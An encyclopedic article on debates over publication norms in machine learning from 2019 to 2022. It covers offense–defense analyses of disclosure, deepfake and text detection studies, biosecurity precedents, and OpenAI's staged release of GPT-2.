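# Publication-norm reforms in machine learning research, 2019–2022

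## How machine learning research is published, and why that became contested

Publication norms are a research field's shared expectations about what its members publish, when, in what form, and with what accompanying information. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer systems improve at a task by training on data, these norms have strongly favoured openness. Researchers make their papers, and often their software, freely available online. Between 2019 and 2022, companies, conference organisers and academics tried to change these norms somewhat by asking authors and reviewers to consider the harm a paper might do and, in a few cases, by withholding material.

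Much of the worry arose because machine learning research is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, software that imitates a particular person's voice can give speech back to a patient who has lost it, but can also help a fraudster pose as someone's daughter on the phone.

### How a result reaches the public

A machine learning team can release a project's paper, code, dataset and weights separately. The paper describes the method and how well it worked. The code lets other people run the method, and the dataset lets them train on the same examples. The weights are the numbers that a neural network arrives at through training. Anyone who has them can use the finished model without paying for the training, which is the expensive part for a large model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out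 that the choice of what to release affects who benefits, because a paper without code or tools is harder for both low-skilled attackers and low-skilled defenders to apply.

Machine learning researchers often first post a paper as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv, before any reviewer has approved it. They also submit it to a conference. Conferences play the role in machine learning that journals play in most sciences, and one of the most prestigious is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Other researchers review each NeurIPS submission, and more senior researchers, called area chairs, weigh the reviews.

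Attendance at NeurIPS rose from 1,354 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019, according to NeurIPS (2020), and 22,011 people took part when the conference moved online in 2020. That year the conference received 9,467 submissions and accepted 1,898, or 20%. Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020) reported that submissions had grown 38% in a single year. NeurIPS (2020) told reviewers to expect about four to six papers each. Any new question for authors therefore went to thousands of teams, and any new duty for reviewers added to the work of people who already had several papers to review.

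Those teams were spread unevenly across the world. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) found that 67% of the papers accepted to NeurIPS in 2020 had at least one North American affiliation, while only three papers had an African one. Google was listed as an affiliation on 13%. About a third of the papers had authors from both companies and universities, so a rule at NeurIPS reaches corporate laboratories as well as academic ones.

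Conference organisers decide which papers enter the official proceedings and what authors must include in their submissions, but they cannot recall a preprint or control the release of a model's weights. Rejected papers can also reach readers. In 2021, NeurIPS gave researchers two weeks to make their rejected papers public, along with the reviews. Companies can bypass conferences altogether, as OpenAI did in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, the language model at the centre of the first big dispute, on its own blog. Some developers of AI tools for biology do much the same, and a researcher quoted by the National Academies said that many of them do not care about publications at all.

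The organisers do have influence over careers. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI observed that formal publication still leads to jobs, tenure, grants and prestige, and so treated conferences and journals as a good place to intervene. The Partnership, a non-profit with partner organisations from industry, universities and civil society, held workshops on responsible publication for two years before issuing its recommendations.

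The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, also recurs in this history. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe worked there when they wrote their analysis of whether publishing helps attackers or defenders. The Centre also published a guide for authors who had to write NeurIPS impact statements.

### Integrity, ethics and consequences

People who called for "responsible research" often meant different things by it. The Partnership on AI found the terms so confused in its workshops that it added an appendix to distinguish them. An imaginary paper on a more accurate face-recognition system shows the differences.

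*Research integrity* requires honest and complete reporting. If a team tries fifty versions of its system and reports only the one that happened to score best, the team has violated research integrity, regardless of how anyone later uses the paper.

*Research ethics* is about how the team did the work. A team that took the photographs from a website without asking the people in them may have wronged those people, even if its reporting is flawless and nobody ever uses the system.

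*Downstream consequences* are the effects on society when others apply the research. For example, a police force might use the resulting system to track members of a persecuted minority. This could happen even if the researchers reported every result truthfully and obtained every consent.

Universities already had ways of dealing with the first two. In the United States, for example, institutional review boards protect the welfare of human participants in federally funded research. The Partnership on AI found that, outside such boards, academia generally had no process for reviewing and reducing the risks of research, and that the boards themselves were poorly suited to dealing with downstream consequences. The reforms were mainly meant to fill this gap.

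The confusion affected how authors responded when NeurIPS asked in 2020 for a statement of "broader impact". Some took the phrase to mean benefits, as the US National Science Foundation uses it for grant proposals. Others thought they should discuss only harms, or that the phrase also covered integrity and ethics. An author who mixes up the categories can answer a question about surveillance by explaining that the dataset was publicly available, and believe this settles the question.

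The categories partly overlap. Researchers under pressure to publish fast make more mistakes and have less time to think about who might use their work.

### Precedents from computer security and biology

Reformers in machine learning looked for procedures in older fields that had also produced knowledge that could hurt people, and computer security offered the most convenient model. A researcher who finds a flaw in software first tells the company that makes it, in private. The company writes a patch and distributes it to users, and then the researcher publishes. Practitioners call this coordinated or responsible disclosure. The wait is usually short. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped to replicate GPT-2 as a master's student at Brown University, told Shevlane and Dafoe that it is often about a month.

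OpenAI borrowed the language of computer security when it described its handling of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The Partnership on AI also drew on that field in *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown* (2021), which was about two security flaws in computer processors. Responsible disclosure, however, depends on someone being able to repair the flaw. When a program can mass-produce convincing fake product reviews, there is no vendor to notify and no software patch that can protect the shoppers who read them. Shevlane and Dafoe based their argument on such differences.

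After someone posted letters containing anthrax to US senators and news agencies in 2001, the government sought advice on biological research that terrorists might exploit. One result was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the Department of Health and Human Services set up in 2005 (Tu, *Between Publishing and Perishing*). The board's first contentious case came within months, when scientists recreated the 1918 influenza virus. The board unanimously recommended publishing the research in full.

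In late 2011 the board faced two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed roughly 60% of the people with reported infections, although some scientists thought the true rate was lower because mild cases go uncounted. The virus had not caused a disaster because it did not pass easily between people. Both groups had altered it so that it travelled through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model human influenza. The groups argued that health authorities needed to know how close the natural virus was to doing the same.

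The board had no legal power over publication, as Epstein explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). In December 2011 it advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the papers without the details that would let someone misuse the work. The editors were unsure how to get those details only to legitimate scientists. In February 2012 a group convened by the World Health Organization urged full publication. The next month the board reversed itself on revised versions of the papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Meanwhile, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish and could face up to six years in prison if he published without one. He applied under protest and got the licence.

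This gives only modest support to control at the point of publication. Other scientists knew the methods and results before the board met, which is why Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who wanted such experiments stopped altogether, called publication controls "utterly futile". The US government drew a similar lesson, and in March 2012 it adopted a policy under which agencies review proposals for dangerous research on 15 listed pathogens and toxins before funding them. A machine learning conference cannot check projects that early, because its reviewers first see them as finished papers.

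The case still interested people in AI. The Partnership on AI wrote about it in *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020), and in its 2021 recommendations it encouraged the field to explore an advisory body of its own. In the recommendations, it also conceded that a US board has no authority abroad, and that the reversal left it unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice.

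The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a vocabulary for such cases. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Falsehoods and propaganda are a separate problem. He divided these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another:

- A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
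- An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, which may be all the guidance a capable person needs. Merely showing that something is possible can be enough to start others working on it.
- An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws notice to a potent possibility, even one already in print.

Cutting the methods from the H5N1 papers would have reduced the data hazard but left the idea public, and the worldwide dispute over the cuts drew attention to it. Bostrom had warned that clumsy suppression often backfires this way. The same distinctions fit machine learning fairly well. Withholding a model's weights keeps the specifics private, but the paper still spreads the idea. When authors list the possible misuses of their own work, they may point malicious readers to the best ones.

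### The pressure before and during the reforms

Some of the pressure for change came from papers that claimed to read people's character from their faces, including work that tried to predict sexual orientation from photographs. In a January 2018 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell asked whether such algorithms reveal orientation "or just expose our stereotypes". The inferences in such papers may be invalid, and a government that persecutes gay people might act on them anyway.

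More such cases in 2020 came too late to have prompted the first reforms but kept the argument going. In May a university announced in a press release that Springer would publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from facial photographs. In June a large group of researchers wrote an open letter asking Springer to withdraw the offer and all publishers to refuse similar studies. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and its proceedings, and had been rejected. In September critics compared a journal article on judging "trustworthiness" from faces to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

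Concern about deliberate attacks had a different origin, a February 2017 workshop at Oxford that brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The workshop led to a report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Its 26 authors expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, to make new ones possible, and to make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. Their examples included automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), swarms of small drones, and propaganda aimed at individuals.

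"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, but it asked researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and let it influence their norms. It proposed exploring risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern. It also suggested "central access" licensing, in which customers use a capability through a provider without receiving the underlying system, and arrangements for sharing some results only within a trusted group. Three of its authors, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, which put a version of this thinking into practice the following year.

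Five weeks after the report, the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed using peer review to reduce the negative impacts of computing. The conference rules developed directly from this proposal, and the Partnership on AI later built on it.

The two concerns call for different remedies. Brundage and colleagues considered only people who set out to undermine someone else's security, and noted that earlier work had paid more attention to unintended harms such as algorithmic bias. Withholding a model's weights may slow down a fraudster, but it doesn't help with a classifier whose makers never noticed it was biased. In that case, the public is better served if researchers disclose more. The reforms in the table below drew on both concerns, though not equally.

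| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues publish their report on malicious use |
| 29 March 2018 | The Future of Computing Academy proposes a change to peer review |
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and begins a staged release, publishing smaller versions of the model first |
| 2020 | NeurIPS requires a broader impact statement in every paper and adds a separate ethics review for papers that reviewers flag |
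| 26 March 2021 | NeurIPS introduces a paper checklist, which replaces the compulsory statement |
| 6 May 2021 | The Partnership on AI publishes six recommendations for responsible publication |

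## The argument over whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Computer security specialists argued about publication long before machine learning researchers did. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) contrasted the computer security cliché that there is "no security through obscurity" with the military one that "loose lips sink ships". He asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it.

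His answer, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, was that it depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Since the two can vary separately, there are four situations:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | *Public domain*: facts that anyone can already look up | *Open source*: program code that many outsiders check for mistakes |
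| **Helps attackers a lot** | *Military*: the location of a minefield | *Information sharing*: a warning that both the police and a suspect could use |

Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. They thought that many AI researchers had simply borrowed their answer from computer security. The teams behind Grover and CTRL, two language models released in 2019, had defended publication much as people defend publishing software flaws. To assess whether those arguments still worked for AI, Shevlane and Dafoe listed the factors that determine this offense–defense balance.

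### The factors on each side

The first factor on the attacker's side is *counterfactual possession*, which is whether attackers would have the knowledge even if the paper never appeared. Publication gives them little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers anyway.

Attackers also need to be able to understand and apply the research. Some never read scientific papers, or could not follow one. Those who can may still find the paper insufficient, because they also need money, equipment or skills that it does not supply. The effect of publishing also depends on *transferability*, which is how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, or the reverse. A forger can learn what to avoid from a detector's design, but a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help people build shelters against nuclear weapons.

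The same questions apply to defenders. Publication may teach them something or simply alert them to a danger, but an alarm is useful only if they had not already noticed. Shevlane and Dafoe then add three factors that concern defenders alone:

- *Resources for finding solutions*: how many more people will work on a defence because of the disclosure?
- *Availability of a solution*: can a small change remove the weakness, or is it fundamental? Can defenders detect the attack, and would detecting it be enough?
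- *Cost of spreading the solution*: can one organisation impose it centrally, or must millions of people each do something?

A good defence can be too expensive to adopt widely. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners could fully protect themselves only by giving up the convenience of master keys and replacing locks building by building. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible, but people in his own field, computer security, expect such disclosures.

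### Who gains most from a paper, its code and its weights

Publication most benefits people who can use the findings but could not have discovered them on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For a voice-cloning method, an intelligence agency with its own speech researchers may be above the zone, while a fraudster who cannot install software is below it.

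Each thing that a team releases helps a different group of people. The paper matters most to skilled people who lacked the idea. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had that idea, the paper helps nearly every other expert. Code matters more to less skilled programmers, since experts can often write their own from the paper. The weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model. An easy-to-use tool helps even novices.

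Publishing the paper but withholding the weights does little to stop an attacker with the money and skill to train the model themselves. It does hold back attackers with less money, at least until someone else pays for the training and releases the weights.

### A software flaw and a cloned voice

Suppose two researchers are deciding whether to publish. One has found a flaw in popular web-server software that lets outsiders read stored passwords, and the other has developed a method for imitating anyone's voice from a short recording. The table shows how each factor applies to the two cases.

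| Factor | Software flaw | Voice-cloning method |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Quite likely. Many people look for flaws, and attackers can pass them on. | A few states and skilled groups might. Most fraudsters could not invent it. |
| Can they absorb and apply it? | Easily, if the researcher includes a working attack program. | Few could work from the paper, but many could use a finished tool. |
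| Is the publication sufficient? | Almost. The attacker also needs an unpatched server. | Not quite. Even with the weights, a fraudster needs a recording and a believable story. |
| Does the knowledge transfer to defence? | Very well. It shows the software's maker what to repair. | Partly. Fake recordings help to train detectors, but they don't show how to protect a listener. |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Often not, because the flaw is one of many hidden ones. | They can guess the threat, and large technology companies might find the method. |
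| Does publication bring in more defenders? | Yes. Engineers start on a patch, and others check similar programs. | Yes. Speech researchers build detectors, and banks review their procedures. |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes. A patch removes the flaw. | Only in part. Detectors make mistakes, and calling back on a known number works only for people who do it. |
| What does it cost to spread? | Little where updates are automatic. | A great deal, if millions of people must stop trusting familiar voices. |

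Some invented numbers show how the factors combine. Suppose that without publication, 20 criminal groups would have the knowledge and each would succeed 100 times a year, for a total of 2,000 successful attacks. Publication raises the number of groups to 200. For the software flaw, a patch blocks 95% of attacks, so each group succeeds five times and the total falls to 1,000. For the cloned voice, warnings and detectors block only 30%, so each group succeeds 70 times and the total rises to 14,000.

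Publication reduces misuse only if the attackers' success rate falls by a larger factor than their number grows. If publication produces ten times as many attackers, defenders must block more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But if nearly all the attackers would have had the method anyway, and publication raises the number of groups only from 20 to 25, blocking slightly more than 20% is enough. Disagreements about whether to publish a paper therefore often stem from different views of what attackers already know.

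### Why AI might be different

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main premise was that social practices are harder to patch than code. AI automates things that normally take human intelligence, so attackers can use it in social interactions, such as phone calls or social media exchanges, where the weakness they exploit may be an ordinary and useful habit.

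In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as good evidence of who is speaking. If they stopped doing so, they would also have to doubt honest colleagues who called. Some researchers had suggested simply warning society about fake text. The two authors replied that constant suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information as well.

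They did not estimate how large the "significant fraction" is, and they called their analysis preliminary. Swire's model doesn't give numbers either. It ranks factors only as high or low, which is why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) described it as only "semi-mathematical". Both models help people find what they disagree about, but people can't use them to decide whether to publish a particular paper without facts about that paper.

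### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that the paper adds little to existing work. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude both arguments. They think an author should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They do, however, consider the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves.

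Suppose five laboratories are close to the same voice-cloning method. Each publishes because it expects the other four to publish, and all five turn out to be right. If all of them had held back, fraudsters might have waited years for the method. There is good reason to treat publication by other laboratories differently from independent discovery by criminals, because a norm among researchers can change only the first.

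The exclusion also deals with harm that accumulates in small steps. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 objected that its text was too hard to steer for use in propaganda, but later models were already becoming easier to steer. The two authors therefore recommend judging the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to. Their example is research on image generation, which people later used to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

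The rule works less well when some of the five laboratories will ignore any norm. A laboratory that withholds a method then loses the benefits of publishing, and fraudsters still get the method a month later. Anyone who ignores this will overestimate how much harm withholding prevents. The rule is better suited to a conference, which decides for thousands of papers at once, than to one team with uncooperative rivals. That team can reasonably ask how much time withholding would gain and whether defenders could use that time.

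### The case for openness

Swire's argument for openness in computer security depends on how often an attacker can try. Secrecy works best against a first attack. An army takes heavy losses when it discovers a hidden minefield, whereas a hacker can buy a copy of a program and attack it thousands of times at home. According to Cybersecurity Wiki, he thought this made secrecy a weak defence for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption. He also thought disclosure helps more when there are many users, nobody can contact only the friendly ones, and no one has the authority to impose a defence on them. The potential victims of voice fraud fit this description fairly well, since a researcher cannot privately warn every bank clerk and grandparent.

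The political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked in *Is this Paper Dangerous?* when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In their model, terrorists and defenders both search for weak points, and publishing general information speeds up both searches. The government should often publish anyway if it and the wider society are much better at searching than the terrorists. Terrorists then gain little by searching longer, because the defenders will probably have fixed the weak points first.

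The calculation is similar for a weak point the government already knows about. Release makes terrorists more likely to know of the target but may make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that release makes it certain that terrorists know of the target but cuts an attack's chance of success from 50% to 30%. If there was already an 80% chance that they knew, the overall danger falls from 40% to 30%. If that chance was only 10%, the danger rises from 5% to 30%.

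One of their cases concerns US-VISIT, the American programme for checking visitors' fingerprints. Two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that a known terrorist could get through by giving poor-quality prints. They also found a remedy, which was to scan more fingers when someone's prints were poor, and the programme was adopting a version of it. Its managers had not thought of the trick, so they had not known to ask these researchers for help. The case is a strong objection to sharing information only with selected experts, because someone must first know who the right experts are.

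Publicity can also force companies to act. Many substations in the American power grid depend on custom-built transformers that take months to replace. The industry became serious about stockpiling spares only after many articles had described the danger. A private warning would have put less pressure on power companies, because they do not bear the full cost of a blackout.

Supporters of openness add that defenders need the attackers' tools. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, used this argument when his team released CTRL. Researchers cannot easily study machine-written propaganda, or train a program to recognise it, without examples.

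These arguments show that publication can improve security even when attackers read it, but not all of them apply to AI. Swire, like Shapiro and Siegel, was mostly discussing information about defences and targets, which owners can use to fix weaknesses. A paper on voice cloning gives people a means of attack, and there may be no owner to act on it and no fix available. Shapiro and Siegel expected openness to help less when the attack directly causes the damage, as with a bomb on an aircraft, unless openness leads to better defences. They also thought that a government should not disclose that its airport swabs miss some class of explosive.

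Security officials and machine learning researchers also have different incentives. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness that someone then attacked. Such officials have a reason to be too secretive. Machine learning researchers get jobs and prestige from publishing, so they are probably biased toward being too open.

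The argument about tools is the hardest to dismiss, but it supports giving defenders access more than it supports publication. A company can give detector makers thousands of sample recordings without releasing its model's weights. However, it will miss outsiders who could help but whom it does not know to ask, as the managers of US-VISIT did.

### How well detection works now

Publishing methods for cloning voices and generating text would be much safer if software could reliably detect the results, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that it could. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and using one on telephone calls could involve surveillance, heavy computing costs and false alarms about ordinary conversations.

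Recent tests of voice detectors mostly support the view that publishing helps attackers. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that AASIST, a well-known detector, had an error rate of 0.83% on a standard laboratory test and 34.8% on fakes collected from the internet. These rates are measured at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech. Cloning a voice can take as little as three seconds of audio.

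Free detectors do especially badly on new speech systems. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between about 48% and 63% on a test where guessing would score 50%. It attributes this to outdated training data, since most such detectors were trained on speech from systems built in 2018 or earlier. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, made 12,000 fake clips with three recent systems and found that detectors that caught one system's fakes could miss another's. Both papers come from companies that sell detectors, and each ranks its own company's product very highly. Their finding that older detectors are weak is easier to believe than those rankings, because the independent results for AASIST show the same pattern.

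These failures partly support the case for openness. If detectors fail because they were trained on old fakes, their makers need new fakes soon after each new cloning system appears.

Human listeners have hardly improved at detecting fake speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people play an online game in which they judged whether clips were real or fake. Accuracy on fakes was 71.2%, close to the 72.9% in a similar 2021 game, but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The comparison is imperfect because the players chose to take part and the newer game used many more cloning systems. Still, growing suspicion of real speech, with no better detection of fakes, is the kind of harm that Shevlane and Dafoe feared.

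The researchers' own detector was right 94.5% of the time in the same game. That accuracy would be less useful on a telephone network, where nearly all calls are genuine. If 100 calls in a million used a cloned voice, and the detector were equally accurate on real and fake speech, it would catch about 95 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 55,000 genuine calls.

Text detectors have a better record on false alarms. In *IdeaLens* (2026), four detectors checked 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Three flagged none, and the fourth flagged 0.01%. Rewritten text can be harder to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light rewriting by another model made machine text easier to detect, but heavy rewriting cut one detector's success from 99.5% to 67.5%. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a comparison in which two free detectors caught 91–94% of text taken straight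 from a model, but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. It's debatable whether a detector should flag rewritten human text, since a person wrote the original.

An attacker can also make human writing look machine-generated. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), inserting invisible characters into human text raised the false-positive rate of Binoculars, a popular detector, from 1% to 62%. Four of the other eight detectors tested were unaffected. A careful defender can choose a better detector or strip out such characters, but has to keep checking for new tricks. A website might still use detectors to filter low-effort spam, but they give much weaker protection against someone willing to test a message before sending it.

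### Whether code is still easy to patch

On the other side of the contrast, Shevlane and Dafoe described software patches as often easy to create, fully effective and quick to spread. The 2026 edition of the telecommunications company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches is less encouraging. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

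AI has since made flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a model that searches software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company had told the maintainers of open-source software about 530 serious flaws, and that they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, which partly explains the low number of patches.

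The backlog was still large in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) called VulnCheck's criticism only partly justified and noted that the record omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft quietly make in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities. The percentage fixed depends heavily on what is counted, but by either count most of the flaws had no confirmed fix.

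Central control makes a big difference, as the framework predicts. Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, whereas open-source projects often rely on volunteers. Social defences can benefit too. Anthropic says its model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The bank could block the payment without teaching the public to recognise fake callers.

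The gap between code and social practices is narrower than it looked in 2020. It remains because people who have learned to doubt strange calls can still fall for the next one, whereas a patch permanently protects a server from the flaw it fixes. Slow repairs also weaken the case for publishing software flaws quickly. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. Anthropic nevertheless plans to move to a 30-day period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes. A shorter wait puts more pressure on maintainers, but if they miss the deadline, their users will be exposed to everyone who reads the announcement.

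### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework addresses deliberate misuse. When a text generator produces racist remarks by accident, there is no attacker, though they suggest that their factors could be adapted to such cases by replacing the attacker with a careless user. The remedy would often be different, because the researchers could repair the model before publishing it. The framework also doesn't cover structural effects, such as unemployment or military instability, which can follow from a technology's spread even if everyone uses it as intended.

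The biggest omission from the analysis is the general value of science. Publication contributes to economic growth, lets researchers in different countries build on each other's work, and gives the public more control over technology. A voice-cloning paper might help fraudsters more than banks and still be worth publishing because it could help patients who have lost their speech. The authors therefore presented their analysis as only one consideration in deciding whether to publish. They also warned that secrecy could make laboratories less accountable, since outsiders learn what they are building partly from published research.

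## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on text from eight million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It could do poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. By 2026, language models could complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

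OpenAI published a paper and a version of GPT-2 about 8% of the full size. It withheld the larger models' weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake content, or automate spam and phishing. The company admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that some other groups could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations could initially publish such a model and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

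### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 in stages after February 2019, when it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review described staged release as a revised position OpenAI took in May. From then on, OpenAI published larger versions one at a time and used what it learned from each to decide about the next.

| Month (2019) | Model size | Released alongside it |
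|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four models |
| August | 774 million | Report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and many older accounts use those figures.

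When deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could use each model size, how soon others would replicate it and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It judged that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter model. Meanwhile, it gave four research institutions access to the larger models. Cornell studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

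### What OpenAI learned about misuse, credibility and detection

In November, OpenAI staff and their partners reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019). The paper divided potential attackers into low-skilled people, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had written code to do it, and the people discussing it showed little technical understanding.

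Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted that talk, which had declined by mid-May. If so, OpenAI's public warning created an attention hazard, though apparently a brief one. The monitoring provides decent evidence about amateurs but very little about intelligence agencies, which don't plan operations on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

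Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested the credibility of GPT-2's output by showing people fake continuations of a real *New York Times* article. In the first study, they hand-picked the most readable continuations, as a propagandist with a human editor could. People found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real articles. A second study used an automatic filter instead, which is closer to how someone would mass-produce spam. Average credibility was then 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

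OpenAI cited the small gain from the 774-million-parameter model to the full model as a reason to release the full model. But the smaller model was public only because OpenAI had released it three months earlier, and the gain from 355 to 774 million parameters had been more than three times as large. Comparing each model only with the one before can miss the gradual build-up of harm that Shevlane and Dafoe warned about.

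Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than the headline figures suggest. In tests where guessing would score 50%, a simple detector based on words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's text but only 74% on the largest's. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when the models chose each word from only the 40 most likely. After OpenAI fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell to 76%.

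A stronger detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full GPT-2 model. But OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because even a small error rate would produce many false accusations. It therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts.

The Middlebury researchers found a more promising use for a weak detector in identifying suspicious accounts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda fairly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing. A moderator could therefore become suspicious of an account if the detector flagged even 1% or 2% of its posts.

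### Objections and a replication

The day after the February decision, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic researchers in the field mostly disliked it. Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Mark Riedl thought that withholding the model made the work look more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating it. Eric Zelikman defended the company in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

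Outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI's motive was safety or publicity. The law professor Rebecca Crootof called this the "pretext problem". Her 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, suggested that researchers who withhold something should still disclose what their system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others could criticise a weak excuse. OpenAI did much of this, but critics still had to trust its account of a model they could not run.

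In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to replicate, and that many interested parties could do the same as they had.

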